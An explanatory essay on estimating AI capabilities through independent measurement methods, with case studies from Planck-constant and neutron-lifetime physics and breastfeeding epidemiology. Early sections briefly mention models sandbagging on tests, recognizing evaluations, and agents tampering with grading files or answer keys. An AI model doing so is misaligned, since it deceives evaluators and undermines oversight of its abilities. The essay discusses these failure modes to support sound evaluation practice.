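# Checking AI capability estimates with independent methods of measurement

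## Why separate methods are used and when their agreement counts

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and governments and outside groups run their own. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's report on practice among the large developers, explains that some developers have written down in advance which abilities they would find intolerable without strong safeguards. One example is the ability to give people with basic technical training real help in building a biological weapon. The tests check whether a new model has any of these abilities.

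Test scores are often hard to interpret, especially low ones. Suppose a model solves 5 of 100 hacking exercises. It may be unable to solve the other 95. The testers may have used a poor prompt or failed to provide the necessary tools. Or the model may have held back, either because it was trained to refuse such requests or because it was sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on a test (researchers have induced this in experiments). Any of these could produce the same 5% score. A second method with different weaknesses might help distinguish between them, whereas repeating the test will not, because whatever lowered the first score will probably lower the next one too.

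*Performance* is what the model did on a particular occasion. *Capability* is what it can do when it is well set up and tries. *Propensity* is what it tends to do when nothing pushes it either way. A model that could write working malware but declines every request to do so has the capability but not the propensity, and its performance on a malware test will be zero. Propensity is harder to measure than capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testers can offer a model a chance to misbehave unobserved and catch it if it does, but a model that passes may have recognized the test.

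The definition of capability depends heavily on the phrase "well set up". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists a model's settings, tools and inference budget (how much text or how many queries it may use) among the conditions that a test report should specify. Most published tests omit these details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched 112,303 research records and kept 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of the full texts on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before they answer, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI fits to a model's results on many benchmarks. That figure depends on testing dates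 that the two researchers often had to infer. The gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated their dates and tested a model with an index score, so the existence of a gap is more certain than its size.

Small deficits in a test's set-up can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine aspects of a test. If each preserves 95% of what the model could do, together they preserve 63%, and at 90% each they preserve 39%. The calculation assumes that the nine effects are independent, which Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge is a simplification, because a good scaffold can make up for a weak prompt.

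### Seven routes to an estimate

A route here means one way of arriving at an estimate, with its own assumptions and ways of failing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can run automated benchmarks quickly but often learn only part of what they need from them, while studies with human experts or novices take longer and are closer to real conditions. The first three rows of the table cover elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, used here to reveal an ability. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect what they encode.

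| Route | What it observes | What it assumes | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Answers from the unchanged model | The wording brings out the skill, and the model tries | Too low; too high if test items have leaked |
| Scaffolding | Work on longer tasks with tools and retries | The software suits the model, and the scoring has no loopholes | Too low; too high if the model cheats |
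| Fine-tuning | Performance after further training on examples | Good examples exist, and the training uncovers a skill that was already there | Too low with poor examples; too high if the training teaches the skill |
| Probes | Internal activations | The model can use whatever the probe can read | Too high as a measure of what the model can do |
| Forecasts from trends | Earlier models' scores against time or computing power | The trend continues | Either way; too low when a new technique breaks the trend |
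| Human trials | People's success at a task with and without the model | Participants and tasks resemble the real ones | Either way; too low if participants use the model poorly |
| Field evidence | Incidents, usage records and finished work | The cases that come to light are typical | Either way; too high if mainly successes surface, too low if users hide them |

The last column helps show how much weight agreement between methods deserves. Prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning mostly underestimate capability, partly for the same reasons. The same team often writes the prompts and builds the scaffold, and a model that refuses a question in a chat window may well refuse it inside a scaffold too. If both methods give a low figure, refusals may be the cause. A probe reads the model's activations and ignores its answer, so it does not need the model to cooperate in the same way. It also tends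 to overestimate capability, because a model can encode a fact without being able to use it. Negative results from a prompt and a probe are therefore better evidence of inability than negative results from two prompts, provided the probe could have detected the relevant information if the model had encoded it.

Forecasts have a weakness when testers rely on them for safety, because many plans assume that a milder precursor ability will appear before the dangerous one and give warning. Barnett and Thiergart object that the abilities may not appear in that order. A third factor, such as a better method of elicitation, could produce both at once.

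Human trials and field evidence also differ from the other methods because they often measure a different construct (the quantity a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score). Carro and colleagues exclude them from capability evaluation because such studies treat the model's help as an intervention and measure its effect in use. A model might answer every question about a laboratory procedure correctly and still give little help to a novice who does not know what to ask. In that case, a high benchmark score and a low trial result could both be correct.

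### Why the best valid result outweighs the average

If a model breaks into a program under fair conditions, that success sets a lower bound on its capability, even if it fails under other conditions. A failure does not show that the model is incapable of the task. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (errors that let an attacker write outside the memory a program has set aside). The Naptime project then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

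The average of those three figures, 59%, does not clearly estimate anything, because it depends mostly on how many poor set-ups the testers happened to try before they found a good one. The highest figure is a better guide to capability, provided the situation of interest also allows several attempts. The 100% figure is the right one for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, while the 71% figure is right for an attacker who gets a single chance.

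Barnett and Thiergart think that no number of failed attempts can establish an upper bound on a model's capability, because no principled method exists for telling when elicitation is as good as it can be. They do allow a weaker conclusion about misuse by people, where testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. If a skilled team with fine-tuning access and a version of the model without refusals can't do it, an amateur with a chat window probably can't either. This bound covers only what certain people can extract, and it no longer holds if the model's weights leak or someone invents a better scaffold. It also doesn't apply to a model acting on its own account, which might use abilities that no tester found.

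This applies only to the highest *valid* result, and a high result can be invalid in several ways. The training data may contain the test questions and their answers, so that the score measures memory. Such leaks are common. Balloccu and colleagues audited 255 studies and found that around 4.7 million benchmark samples had reached the models under test in about a year (cited in Gringras and Salahshoor). An agent with access to the grading files may alter them or find the answer key, and get credit for a task it never did. A model that succeeds after fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions may have learned the skill from them. The result then shows what the model can do after that much training, which should matter to anyone with access to the weights, but it doesn't show that the model already had the ability. Fine-tuning also requires examples, and Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody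 can train a model to display a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

Chance can also inflate a score. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 50% will usually score between about 45% and 55%. If testers try twenty equally good prompts and the errors are independent, the highest score will be about nine points too high on average. Testers can easily avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on a fresh set.

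### The argument from coincidence

The case for a second method is much older than AI. The philosopher Ian Hacking illustrates it in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) with an example from microscopy. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets show small dots called dense bodies, which might be real structures or artifacts of the microscope. The biologist Richard Skaer placed slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. He then stained the specimens and photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement. Hacking calls electron transmission and fluorescence "essentially unrelated chunks of physics" and argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false picture. Skaer had expected to show that the dots were artifacts,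 but he changed his mind after five minutes with the finished photographs.

Hacking calls such agreement an excellent but not conclusive reason for belief. Part of its strength comes from the detail of the match. Two methods that can each return only "yes" or "no" will agree half the time even if their results are coin tosses, whereas two methods will hardly ever place a dozen dots in the same positions by luck. Similarly, agreement that a model "can hack" is weak evidence, but agreement on which 30 of 50 exercises it can solve is much stronger evidence.

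The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) formalized the argument in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*: if m independent routes to a conclusion each fail with probability p, they all fail together with probability p^m, which shrinks fast as m grows. He also warned that investigators may presume independence on weak grounds, in which case the agreement is illusory.

Suppose three tests each miss a real ability 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of cases, or 0.8%. Now suppose that in 10% of cases a common cause, such as a refusal habit that affects every test, makes all three fail together, while each test's overall miss rate stays at 20%. In the remaining 90% of cases, where failures are still independent, each test must then miss with probability 1/9, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that all three miss is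 now 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%. This is more than twelve times the earlier figure, even though each test's own miss rate is unchanged, and adding more tests of the same kind will never bring it below 10%.

The effect on belief is just as large. Suppose the odds are even that the model has the ability and, for simplicity, that the tests never give a false positive. One negative result lowers the probability that the model has the ability to about 17%, and three independent negatives lower it to 0.8%. If the tests share the common cause of error, three negatives lower it only to 9%. Such a cause is called a shared error, meaning a fault that moves two or more methods in the same direction, so that they agree but are all wrong.

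Correlated errors also make numerical estimates less informative. The average of n independent estimates of equal quality has 1/n of the variance of a single one. If the errors of every pair have correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, and the n estimates are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five estimates with r = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5. A hundred are equivalent to less than 1.7, so two independent estimates give a more precise average than any number of estimates with this correlation. Close agreement does not reveal the problem, since correlated errors make the estimates cluster more tightly. Physicists use the Birge ratio to detect the opposite problem, results that scatter more than their stated errors allow.

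### What kind of independence

Methods that use different equipment can still share a source of error. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes the mesosome, a structure that cell biologists of the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found inside bacteria. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, after fixing the cells by several methods, and biochemists went on to purify it and look for its function. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artifact. The different observations had relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

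Finding a shared error removes some of the support for a conclusion but does not refute it. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA passes inherited traits between certain bacteria. Critics replied that all six came from analyses of the same purified extract, which might have contained up to 5% protein that no one could detect. The criticism was fair, but DNA does pass on these traits.

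Stegenga and Menon then give a probabilistic condition for independence under which agreement is sure to help. Given that the hypothesis is true, the result of one test must not change the probability of the other's result, and the same must hold given that the hypothesis is false. The three tests with a common cause violate this condition. When the model has the ability, each test misses it 20% of the time, but once one test has missed it, the chance that a second also misses it rises to 56%.

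They show with an invented murder that even methods with nothing physical in common can fail the condition. Half the suspects come from La Jolla, California, and of these, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, against 40% and 40% of the other suspects. A blond hair at the scene therefore makes it more likely that the murderer came from La Jolla, and so does a spot of type A blood. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40% of the rest, so the two clues together make it less likely. They admit that such cases are contrived and do not suggest that these are especially common. The practical difficulty is that investigators seldom know the joint probabilities. AI researchers have an unusual advantage here, because they can hide a known ability in a model and count how often two methods both miss it.

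Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a probability model of scientific testing in which two positive results from one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more than one positive result from each of two instruments. For example, a hypothesis might start with a 50% chance of being true, and each instrument might have a 20% chance of being reliable. A reliable instrument always gives the right answer, and an unreliable one gives a positive result at random 20% of the time. Two positives from the same instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 88%, while positives from two separate instruments raise it to 84%. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repeated result is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

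These figures depend on the assumption that unreliable instruments give random results. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) instead assumes systematic bias, so that an unreliable instrument that gives a false positive once will do so every time. With the same numbers, a second positive from the same instrument leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 69%, while positives from two separate instruments still raise it to 84%. Systematic bias is usually the better assumption for AI tests, because a leaked question is still leaked on the second run and a bug in a scaffold is still there.

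Even so, varied evidence is not always stronger. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, kept the assumption of bias and found further exceptions when "varied" evidence means evidence about different consequences of a hypothesis. Suppose a sign appears in 20% of cases when the hypothesis is true and in 1% when it is false. Each source is reliable half the time, and otherwise is equally likely to report "yes" or "no" regardless of the facts. Two sources that both report the same sign raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 71%, while two that report different signs of equal quality raise it only to 65%. This seems sensible. If someone reports that a model has carried out a rare and difficult attack, checking that attack again may be more useful than a report of another one. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the preference for varied evidence is at best a rule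 of thumb with exceptions.

### When the routes disagree

The argument from coincidence applies when methods agree, but Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues that they usually don't, and that the argument then offers no guidance. In his example, clinicians with long experience of influenza outbreaks tended to believe that the virus spreads by contact. Virologists and occupational health experts thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models and a grounded airplane on which one passenger had infected many others. Using more methods had increased the disagreement, and the results were hard to compare. In such cases, Stegenga writes, the appeal to multiple methods is "worse than useless". Results are often hard to compare in AI too, where one study reports the percentage of questions answered correctly and another reports hours saved.

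This is too strong, and Wimsatt had partly answered it decades earlier. His procedure is to look for results that hold across methods, then find out under what conditions they hold and explain the failures. He lists using mismatches to recalibrate instruments among its purposes. Hey (2015) replied to Stegenga along related lines in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, with examples from clinical research, and defended agreement as an aim of inquiry. The 5% and 71% results for GPT-4 Turbo disagreed sharply, but the disagreement was informative because the new scaffold explained it. Stegenga's complaint still holds when nobody can find the cause of a disagreement and a decision has to be made anyway.

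Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, take up that situation. They start from the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who wanted to know what Black households in Philadelphia earned in the 1890s. He had four ways of estimating a family's income and did not fully trust any of them, so he accepted the answer that at least three agreed on. They model a worst case for this policy. A question has four possible answers, one method is always right, two others guess at random, and the investigator does not know which is which. Picking one method at random gives the right answer with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4, or 8/16. Following the majority, and choosing at random when all three methods differ, raises this to 9/16. In 7/16 of cases at least one guesser is right, which gives the right answer a majority. In another 6/16 all three methods differ, and a random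 choice among them is right a third of the time, which adds 2/16.

The margin is small, and the result depends on the assumption that the methods err independently. Heesen and colleagues leave open how much correlation would eliminate the advantage. In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin objects that their rule has the investigator gamble when the methods conflict, and argues that it is better to withhold judgement. That is often good advice for a scholar, but a developer with a release date has to act on some assumption about the AI model, and delaying the release is also a choice with drawbacks.

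Neither rule carries over directly to capability tests, because both suit methods that can err in any direction, and elicitation mostly underestimates what a model can do. Suppose two prompting studies fail to get a working exploit out of a model and one scaffolded run succeeds. The majority result is "no", and withholding judgement gives no answer. But if the scaffolded run was free of leaks and cheating, the model can write the exploit, and the two failures show only that those prompts didn't work. Taking the majority result makes more sense for forecasts, or for estimates of how much a model speeds up someone's work, where an error is about as likely to be too high as too low.

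## Physics: the Planck constant and the neutron lifetime

Physicists publish measured constants with their uncertainties, so when two methods give different values, anyone can calculate whether the gap is larger than chance should produce. Two unrelated methods of measuring the Planck constant gave values close enough for governments to base the kilogram on the result in 2019. Physicists don't know why two ways of measuring the lifetime of a free neutron, which is about 880 seconds, still give results almost ten seconds apart.

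### Two routes to the Planck constant

Until May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder near Paris, the international prototype. Metrologists, who study measurement, wanted to define it by a fixed value of the Planck constant, h, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. To keep the kilogram unchanged, they first had to measure h against the prototype.

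One method uses a Kibble balance. The operator hangs a mass m from a coil in a magnetic field and adjusts the current I until the magnetic force supports the weight. This gives mg = BLI, where g is the local acceleration of gravity and BL depends on the field and the length of the wire. BL is hard to measure directly, so the operator then moves the coil through the same field at a speed v, which generates a voltage V = BLv. Combining the equations eliminates BL and gives mgv = VI. Two quantum effects allow V and I to be measured in terms of h and the electron charge e. One gives voltages in terms of h/2e, and the other gives resistances in terms of h/e². Since the current is a voltage divided by a resistance, e cancels in the product VI and h remains.

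The other method, X-ray crystal density, counts the atoms in a sphere of silicon that weighs about a kilogram. A silicon crystal is made of identical small cubes, each containing eight atoms. Researchers measure the side of the cube, a, with X-rays and the volume of the sphere, V, with laser light, so the sphere contains 8V/a³ atoms. Dividing the sphere's mass by this number gives the mass of one atom. Other experiments have measured the ratio of h to the mass of an atom very precisely, and multiplying the atom's mass by that ratio gives h. The main possible sources of error are impurities, missing atoms and the thin layer of oxide on the surface, none of which affects a Kibble balance.

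At first, a balance at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a sphere of enriched silicon gave incompatible results for the Planck constant, h. CODATA, the group that recommends standard values of the constants, therefore doubled the uncertainty of h in its 2010 edition. Without the doubling, the uncertainty would have been 2.2 parts in 100 million, according to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012).

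### Conditions set in advance

The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM) set out its requirements in Recommendation 1 of its 14th meeting (2013). At least three independent experiments, including work with both methods, had to give consistent values of h with uncertainties of no more than 5 parts in 100 million, and at least one had to reach 2 parts in 100 million. For a kilogram, 5 parts in 100 million is 50 micrograms, roughly the weight of an eyelash. The laboratories also had to compare their mass standards as directly as possible with the international prototype.

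That last comparison guarded against an error common to both methods. If a laboratory's reference weight is wrong, its value of h is wrong by the same proportion whether it uses a balance or a sphere, so agreement between the two methods could not expose the error. In 2014 the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) checked its working standards, which it used to calibrate weights for laboratories around the world, against the prototype and found that they were off by about 35 micrograms.

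Metrologists never fully explained the earlier gap. NIST's old balance had given two conflicting results, which NIST combined with an extra uncertainty to cover the difference. It then built a new balance. Wood and Pachucki (2017), in *Report on the Meeting of the CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants*, list the results that followed. The new NIST balance reached an uncertainty of 1.3 parts in 100 million, and a Canadian one reached 0.91. A Japanese team remeasured an older silicon sphere, and its result agreed with the Canadian balance's even though the two methods are completely different. But a sphere from a new crystal gave a value about 2.9 parts in 100 million higher, more than twice its stated uncertainty. The task group discussed surface layers, carbon impurities and the spacing of the atoms, but the cause was not yet clear.

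The usual test of whether such results are consistent starts from chi-squared. For each result, take its distance from the weighted average, divide by its uncertainty, and square. The weights are the inverse squares of the uncertainties, and the sum over all results is χ². If the uncertainties are right and the errors are independent, χ² should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which for n results and one average is n − 1. The Birge ratio, as Mana, Massa and Predescu (2020), in *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data*, define it, is

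R = √(χ² / (n − 1)).

A ratio near one means that the results scatter about as much as their uncertainties predict. BIPM slides on the 2014 data give χ² = 8.49 for five values of the Planck constant, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio was 0.89 for the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy.

By 2017 the values of the Planck constant, h, were less consistent. Stock and Davidson (2026) recall in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* that some of the eight results differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. The committee went ahead anyway. CCM (2017) listed the 2013 conditions as met but left out the word "consistent", and acknowledged that the most recent results failed the chi-squared test.

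Dropping a condition after seeing the data defeats much of the purpose of setting it. The committee at least dropped it openly and limited the consequences. CODATA widened the uncertainty of h from 6 to 10 parts in a billion before fixing the value at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The committee also asked laboratories to calibrate weights from a shared consensus value, rather than their own experiments, until those experiments agreed.

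With h fixed, any disagreement now appears in the masses that laboratories assign to a weight. The figures in Stock and Davidson's tables give Birge ratios of about 0.93, 1.05 and 0.81 for the 2019, 2021 and 2024 comparisons, so the results scatter about as much as expected from the laboratories' uncertainties. The ratio can still hide a conflict between two precise experiments if the others are imprecise. In 2021 the masses from the Canadian balance and a German silicon sphere differed by 50 micrograms, or 2.8 times their combined uncertainty. By 2024 the difference was 28 micrograms, or 1.5 times the combined uncertainty. Laboratories were still using a consensus value in 2026.

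### Two values for the neutron lifetime

A neutron outside an atomic nucleus decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino after about 15 minutes on average. In the beam method, physicists send slow neutrons through a known volume, count the decays there by detecting the protons they produce, and divide the number of neutrons in the volume by the number of decays per second. In the bottle method, they store extremely slow neutrons and count how many remain after different times. *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (Silagadze, 2026) gives averages of 888.0 ± 2.0 seconds for the beam method and 878.4 ± 0.5 seconds for the bottle method.

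The most obvious errors would make the beam lifetime longer than the bottle lifetime, as observed. If a beam experiment misses 1% of the protons, decay looks slower and the lifetime comes out about nine seconds too long. If neutrons leak out of a bottle, the lifetime comes out too short. A leak that removed each neutron after an average of 81,000 seconds (about 23 hours) would explain the whole gap.

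The bottle experiments also disagree among themselves. The Particle Data Group's *n MEAN LIFE* averages eight of them. The table combines each experiment's statistical and systematic errors into one uncertainty, and the last column gives each experiment's contribution to χ².

| Trap and year of publication | Lifetime (s) | Uncertainty (s) | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic and gravitational, 2025 | 877.82 | 0.29 | 3.02 |
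| Magnetic and gravitational, 2018 | 878.3 | 1.89 | 0.00 |
| Asymmetric magnetic, 2018 | 877.7 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Gravitational, with walls, 2018 | 881.5 | 0.92 | 11.90 |
| Double bottle, with walls, 2015 | 880.2 | 1.20 | 2.46 |
| Material bottle, 2012 | 882.5 | 2.05 | 4.15 |
| Material bottle, 2010 | 880.7 | 1.77 | 1.81 |
| Gravitational, with walls, 2005 | 878.5 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

The weighted average is 878.3 seconds and χ² is 24.1, so the Birge ratio is √(24.1/7), or 1.85. Adding the best beam result, 887.7 ± 2.2, raises it to about 2.3. For two values, the ratio is the gap between them divided by their combined uncertainty. For the beam and bottle averages, that is 9.6/2.06, or about 4.7.

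Half of the χ² for the bottles comes from a single experiment, but the results in the table also differ by type of trap. The three magnetic traps average 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds and the five traps with walls average 880.0 ± 0.5 seconds. Neutrons can be lost when they hit a wall, and neglecting that loss would make the second figure too low, but it is the higher of the two. If the walls cause the difference, the teams may have corrected for too much loss.

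### Averaging results that disagree

A high Birge ratio shows that some of the values or their uncertainties are wrong, but not which ones. The simplest response is to multiply the uncertainty of the average by the ratio. The Particle Data Group does this for the eight bottle experiments, which raises the uncertainty from 0.23 to 0.43 seconds and gives its published value of 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds. The method treats every team as having underestimated its error by the same factor, so the average doesn't change and the most precise experiment keeps two thirds of the total weight.

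Another response is to add the same extra variance to every result, to represent unexplained differences between laboratories. Metrologists call the square root of this variance "dark uncertainty". In one common version, they increase it until χ² equals n − 1. For the bottle experiments this takes a dark uncertainty of 1.3 seconds, and the average becomes 879.3 ± 0.6 seconds. The most precise experiment then has a fifth of the total weight, because its own uncertainty of 0.29 seconds is small compared with the 1.3 seconds that all the experiments share. The change of method moves the average by a full second, using the same data.

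According to *Bayesian model selection* (2021), physicists and chemists generally prefer the Birge ratio, while medical researchers prefer the added term. The paper's simulations favor the added term because it still estimates the average well when the errors follow the Birge model, whereas the Birge method can estimate it poorly when the errors follow the added-term model. *Atomic clock frequency ratios* (2025) also warns that the Birge method can give a biased average when the excess scatter is large compared with the individual uncertainties. Neither method can detect an error that all the results share, so *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a study of measurements in chip manufacturing, treats dark uncertainty as a lower bound on the missing uncertainty.

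Dark uncertainty can shrink when someone finds its cause. NIST's Kibble balance had a dark uncertainty of 24.3 parts in a billion in the 2019 and 2021 comparisons. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST cut this to 8.8 parts in a billion for the next comparison after detailed investigations.

Sometimes it is better not to combine the results. The dark uncertainty method gives 883.0 ± 4.8 seconds when applied to the beam and bottle averages. But if one of the two methods has a fault, the true value is probably near 878 or 888, and 883 is a poor estimate in both cases. The Particle Data Group leaves the beam result out of its average and lists it separately. This avoids a meaningless midpoint, but anyone who uses that average is in effect accepting the bottle result over the beam result.

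### Explanations and new measurements

The gap might also be real. The bottle method measures neutron losses of every kind, while the beam method counts only decays that produce a proton. In 2018 Fornal and Grinstein proposed that about 1% of neutrons decay into unseen "dark" particles, in which case both measurements would be correct. This proposal can be checked because theory predicts the lifetime from a separately measured property, the strength of the neutron's axial coupling to the weak force. *Bulk viscosity from neutron decays to dark baryons in neutron star matter* (2025) notes that, using measurements of this coupling since 2002, ordinary decay alone accounts for the bottle lifetime, which leaves no room for 1% of neutrons to decay into dark particles. The argument depends on discarding older measurements, which gave a different coupling.

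Another proposal is that neutrons turn into invisible "mirror" neutrons in the strong magnetic fields of the beam experiments. Several experiments have tightly constrained this idea, and *No show again for mirror neutrons* (Dumé, 2026) reports another unsuccessful search at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. A third proposal is that some neutrons begin in an excited state that decays more slowly. This could affect the two methods differently because beam experiments observe neutrons 2 to 25 milliseconds after they leave the reactor, and bottle experiments more than 300 seconds after. Silagadze calculates that in the standard version of this hypothesis, the early universe would have produced far too much helium.

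Ordinary experimental error is still a plausible explanation, though nobody has identified a specific error. Critics have questioned the beam experiments, and other physicists have rebutted the criticism. One possible source of error is leftover gas, because a trapped proton that takes an electron from a gas molecule becomes a neutral atom and can go uncounted. *Detection of molecular hydrogen in a neutron beam lifetime experiment* (2025) examines this kind of contamination.

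The most useful new evidence comes from J-PARC, an accelerator laboratory in Japan, where physicists use a beam but detect the electrons from the decays. They measured a lifetime of 877.2 seconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 1.7 seconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 4 seconds. This agrees with the bottle experiments and is 2.3 standard deviations below the earlier beam results. The older beam average comes almost entirely from two experiments, published in 1996 and 2013, that both trapped protons. The disagreement may therefore be between proton counting and all the other methods. The amount of helium left over from the Big Bang, which depends on how fast neutrons decay, supports this. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) infers a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds, 2.4 standard deviations below the proton-counting value. Neither result is precise enough to resolve the disagreement,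 and the helium figure also assumes the standard theory of the early universe.

In January, CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026) reported that beam and magnetic-trap measurements still disagreed by about five standard deviations. According to the article, new results from Los Alamos, NIST, J-PARC and the Paul Scherrer Institute should clarify the situation in the coming years. NIST's neutron source restarted only in August 2026, after a shutdown of five and a half years (Feder, 2026, *NIST neutron source restarts after prolonged closure*). *A perfect crystal neutron loop cavity* (2026) describes a new kind of bottle experiment, which would store neutrons about 100,000 times more energetic than those in existing bottles and would have entirely different systematic errors.

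### Overconfidence and blind analysis

Stated uncertainties in physical constants have often been too small. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2012; first published in 1986) compared older values with later, more accurate ones and found larger errors than the stated uncertainties allowed. For example, in 1941 Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 ± 4 kilometers per second for the speed of light. The modern value, 299,792, differs from his by about four times his stated uncertainty.

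One reason may be that physicists look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them, and stop looking once it matches what they expect. This is difficult to rule out in the neutron data. One team published a lifetime of 885.4 ± 1.0 seconds in 2000, and a different group published 878.5 seconds in 2005. In 2012 the first team reported 881.6 ± 2.1 seconds after reanalyzing its corrections, and another reanalysis that year lowered a 1989 result from 887.6 to 882.5 seconds. Both revisions moved toward the 2005 value. They may well be right, but the people who made them knew that the newer evidence favored a shorter lifetime.

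In a blind analysis, someone outside the analysis adds a secret offset to the data or rescales it by a secret factor. The team then chooses which data to reject, works out its corrections and estimates its uncertainties without knowing what answer they lead to. The team learns the secret number only when these choices are final, and it publishes whatever result follows. The Los Alamos team had three groups separately analyze its 2017 and 2018 neutron data this way, and they reached consistent results. That makes it unlikely that the analysts steered toward an expected lifetime. Their agreement doesn't rule out a fault in the trap, because all three groups worked from the same recorded counts.

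## Epidemiology: breastfeeding studies with different biases

Epidemiologists often cannot run an experiment to test whether something causes a disease. They observe people instead, and those exposed to the suspected cause usually differ from the rest in other ways. In Britain, better-off mothers are more likely to breastfeed, and their children also tend to be slimmer and to score higher on intelligence tests. Social class is therefore a confounder, a factor linked to both the exposure and the outcome. Epidemiologists can adjust for class statistically, but if they measure it crudely, some of its influence remains in the result. A larger study with the same crude measure will have less random error but the same bias.

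Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend comparing approaches whose main biases are unrelated, a practice they call triangulation. The approaches must address the same causal question, taking into account how long and at what age people were exposed. Researchers should name the main biases of each approach and, where possible, state which way each bias would push the result. Ideally, some approaches are biased in opposite directions.

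One example of opposite biases is a study of bowel cancer that asks patients about a suspected cause, such as something in their diet. If the researchers compare the patients with healthy people, the effect will probably look too large, because sick people tend to over-report anything they have heard is dangerous. If they compare them with patients who have other cancers, both groups should recall in much the same way, so faulty recall is much less likely to explain a link. But the suspected cause may have contributed to the other cancers too, which would make its effect on bowel cancer look too small. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025) point out in *Evidence triangulation in health research* that if the two estimates differ, the true effect probably lies between them. This assumes that the researchers have correctly judged the direction of each bias.

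Lawlor and colleagues do not count running several statistical adjustments on one dataset as triangulation, because every adjustment uses the same badly measured confounders. The three groups that analyzed the Los Alamos neutron counts had the same limitation.

### Britain, Brazil and Belarus

In *What are the causal effects of breastfeeding on IQ*, Brion, Lawlor and colleagues (2011) looked for a place where breastfeeding was only weakly related to social class. They compared about 5,000 children born in south-west England in the early 1990s with children born in 1993 in Pelotas, a city in southern Brazil. The Brazilian sample had data on body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) and blood pressure for about 1,080 children, but on IQ for only 506.

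The researchers first checked that breastfeeding was more strongly linked to the mother's education in England than in Pelotas, Brazil. In England, the odds that a mother was still breastfeeding at three months were 13 times as high at the top of the educational scale as at the bottom. In Pelotas they were 1.5 times as high, and the data were compatible with no difference. The mother's education predicted the child's IQ equally well in both places, with a gap of about 21 points between top and bottom. Class could therefore create a false link between breastfeeding and IQ in England, but much less easily in Pelotas. If class explained the English results, the links should be weaker or absent in Pelotas.

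In the table, the English and Brazilian figures are the average change for each step up a four-level scale of breastfeeding duration, from under one month to six months or more. They are adjusted for the child's sex and for the parents' income, education and occupation. The Belarusian figures come from a randomized trial and compare children born in hospitals that promoted breastfeeding with those born in other hospitals. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

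| Outcome | Pelotas, Brazil | England | Belarus (trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ (points) | 1.97 (0.88 to 3.05) | 0.97 (0.62 to 1.32) | 5.9 (−1.0 to 12.8) |
| BMI (kg/m²) | 0.14 (−0.07 to 0.36) | −0.16 (−0.22 to −0.09) | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.3) |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | −0.13 (−0.83 to 0.57) | −0.35 (−0.55 to −0.14) | 0.2 (−2.9 to 3.3) |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 0.05 (−0.50 to 0.60) | −0.16 (−0.31 to −0.01) | 0.2 (−1.8 to 2.2) |

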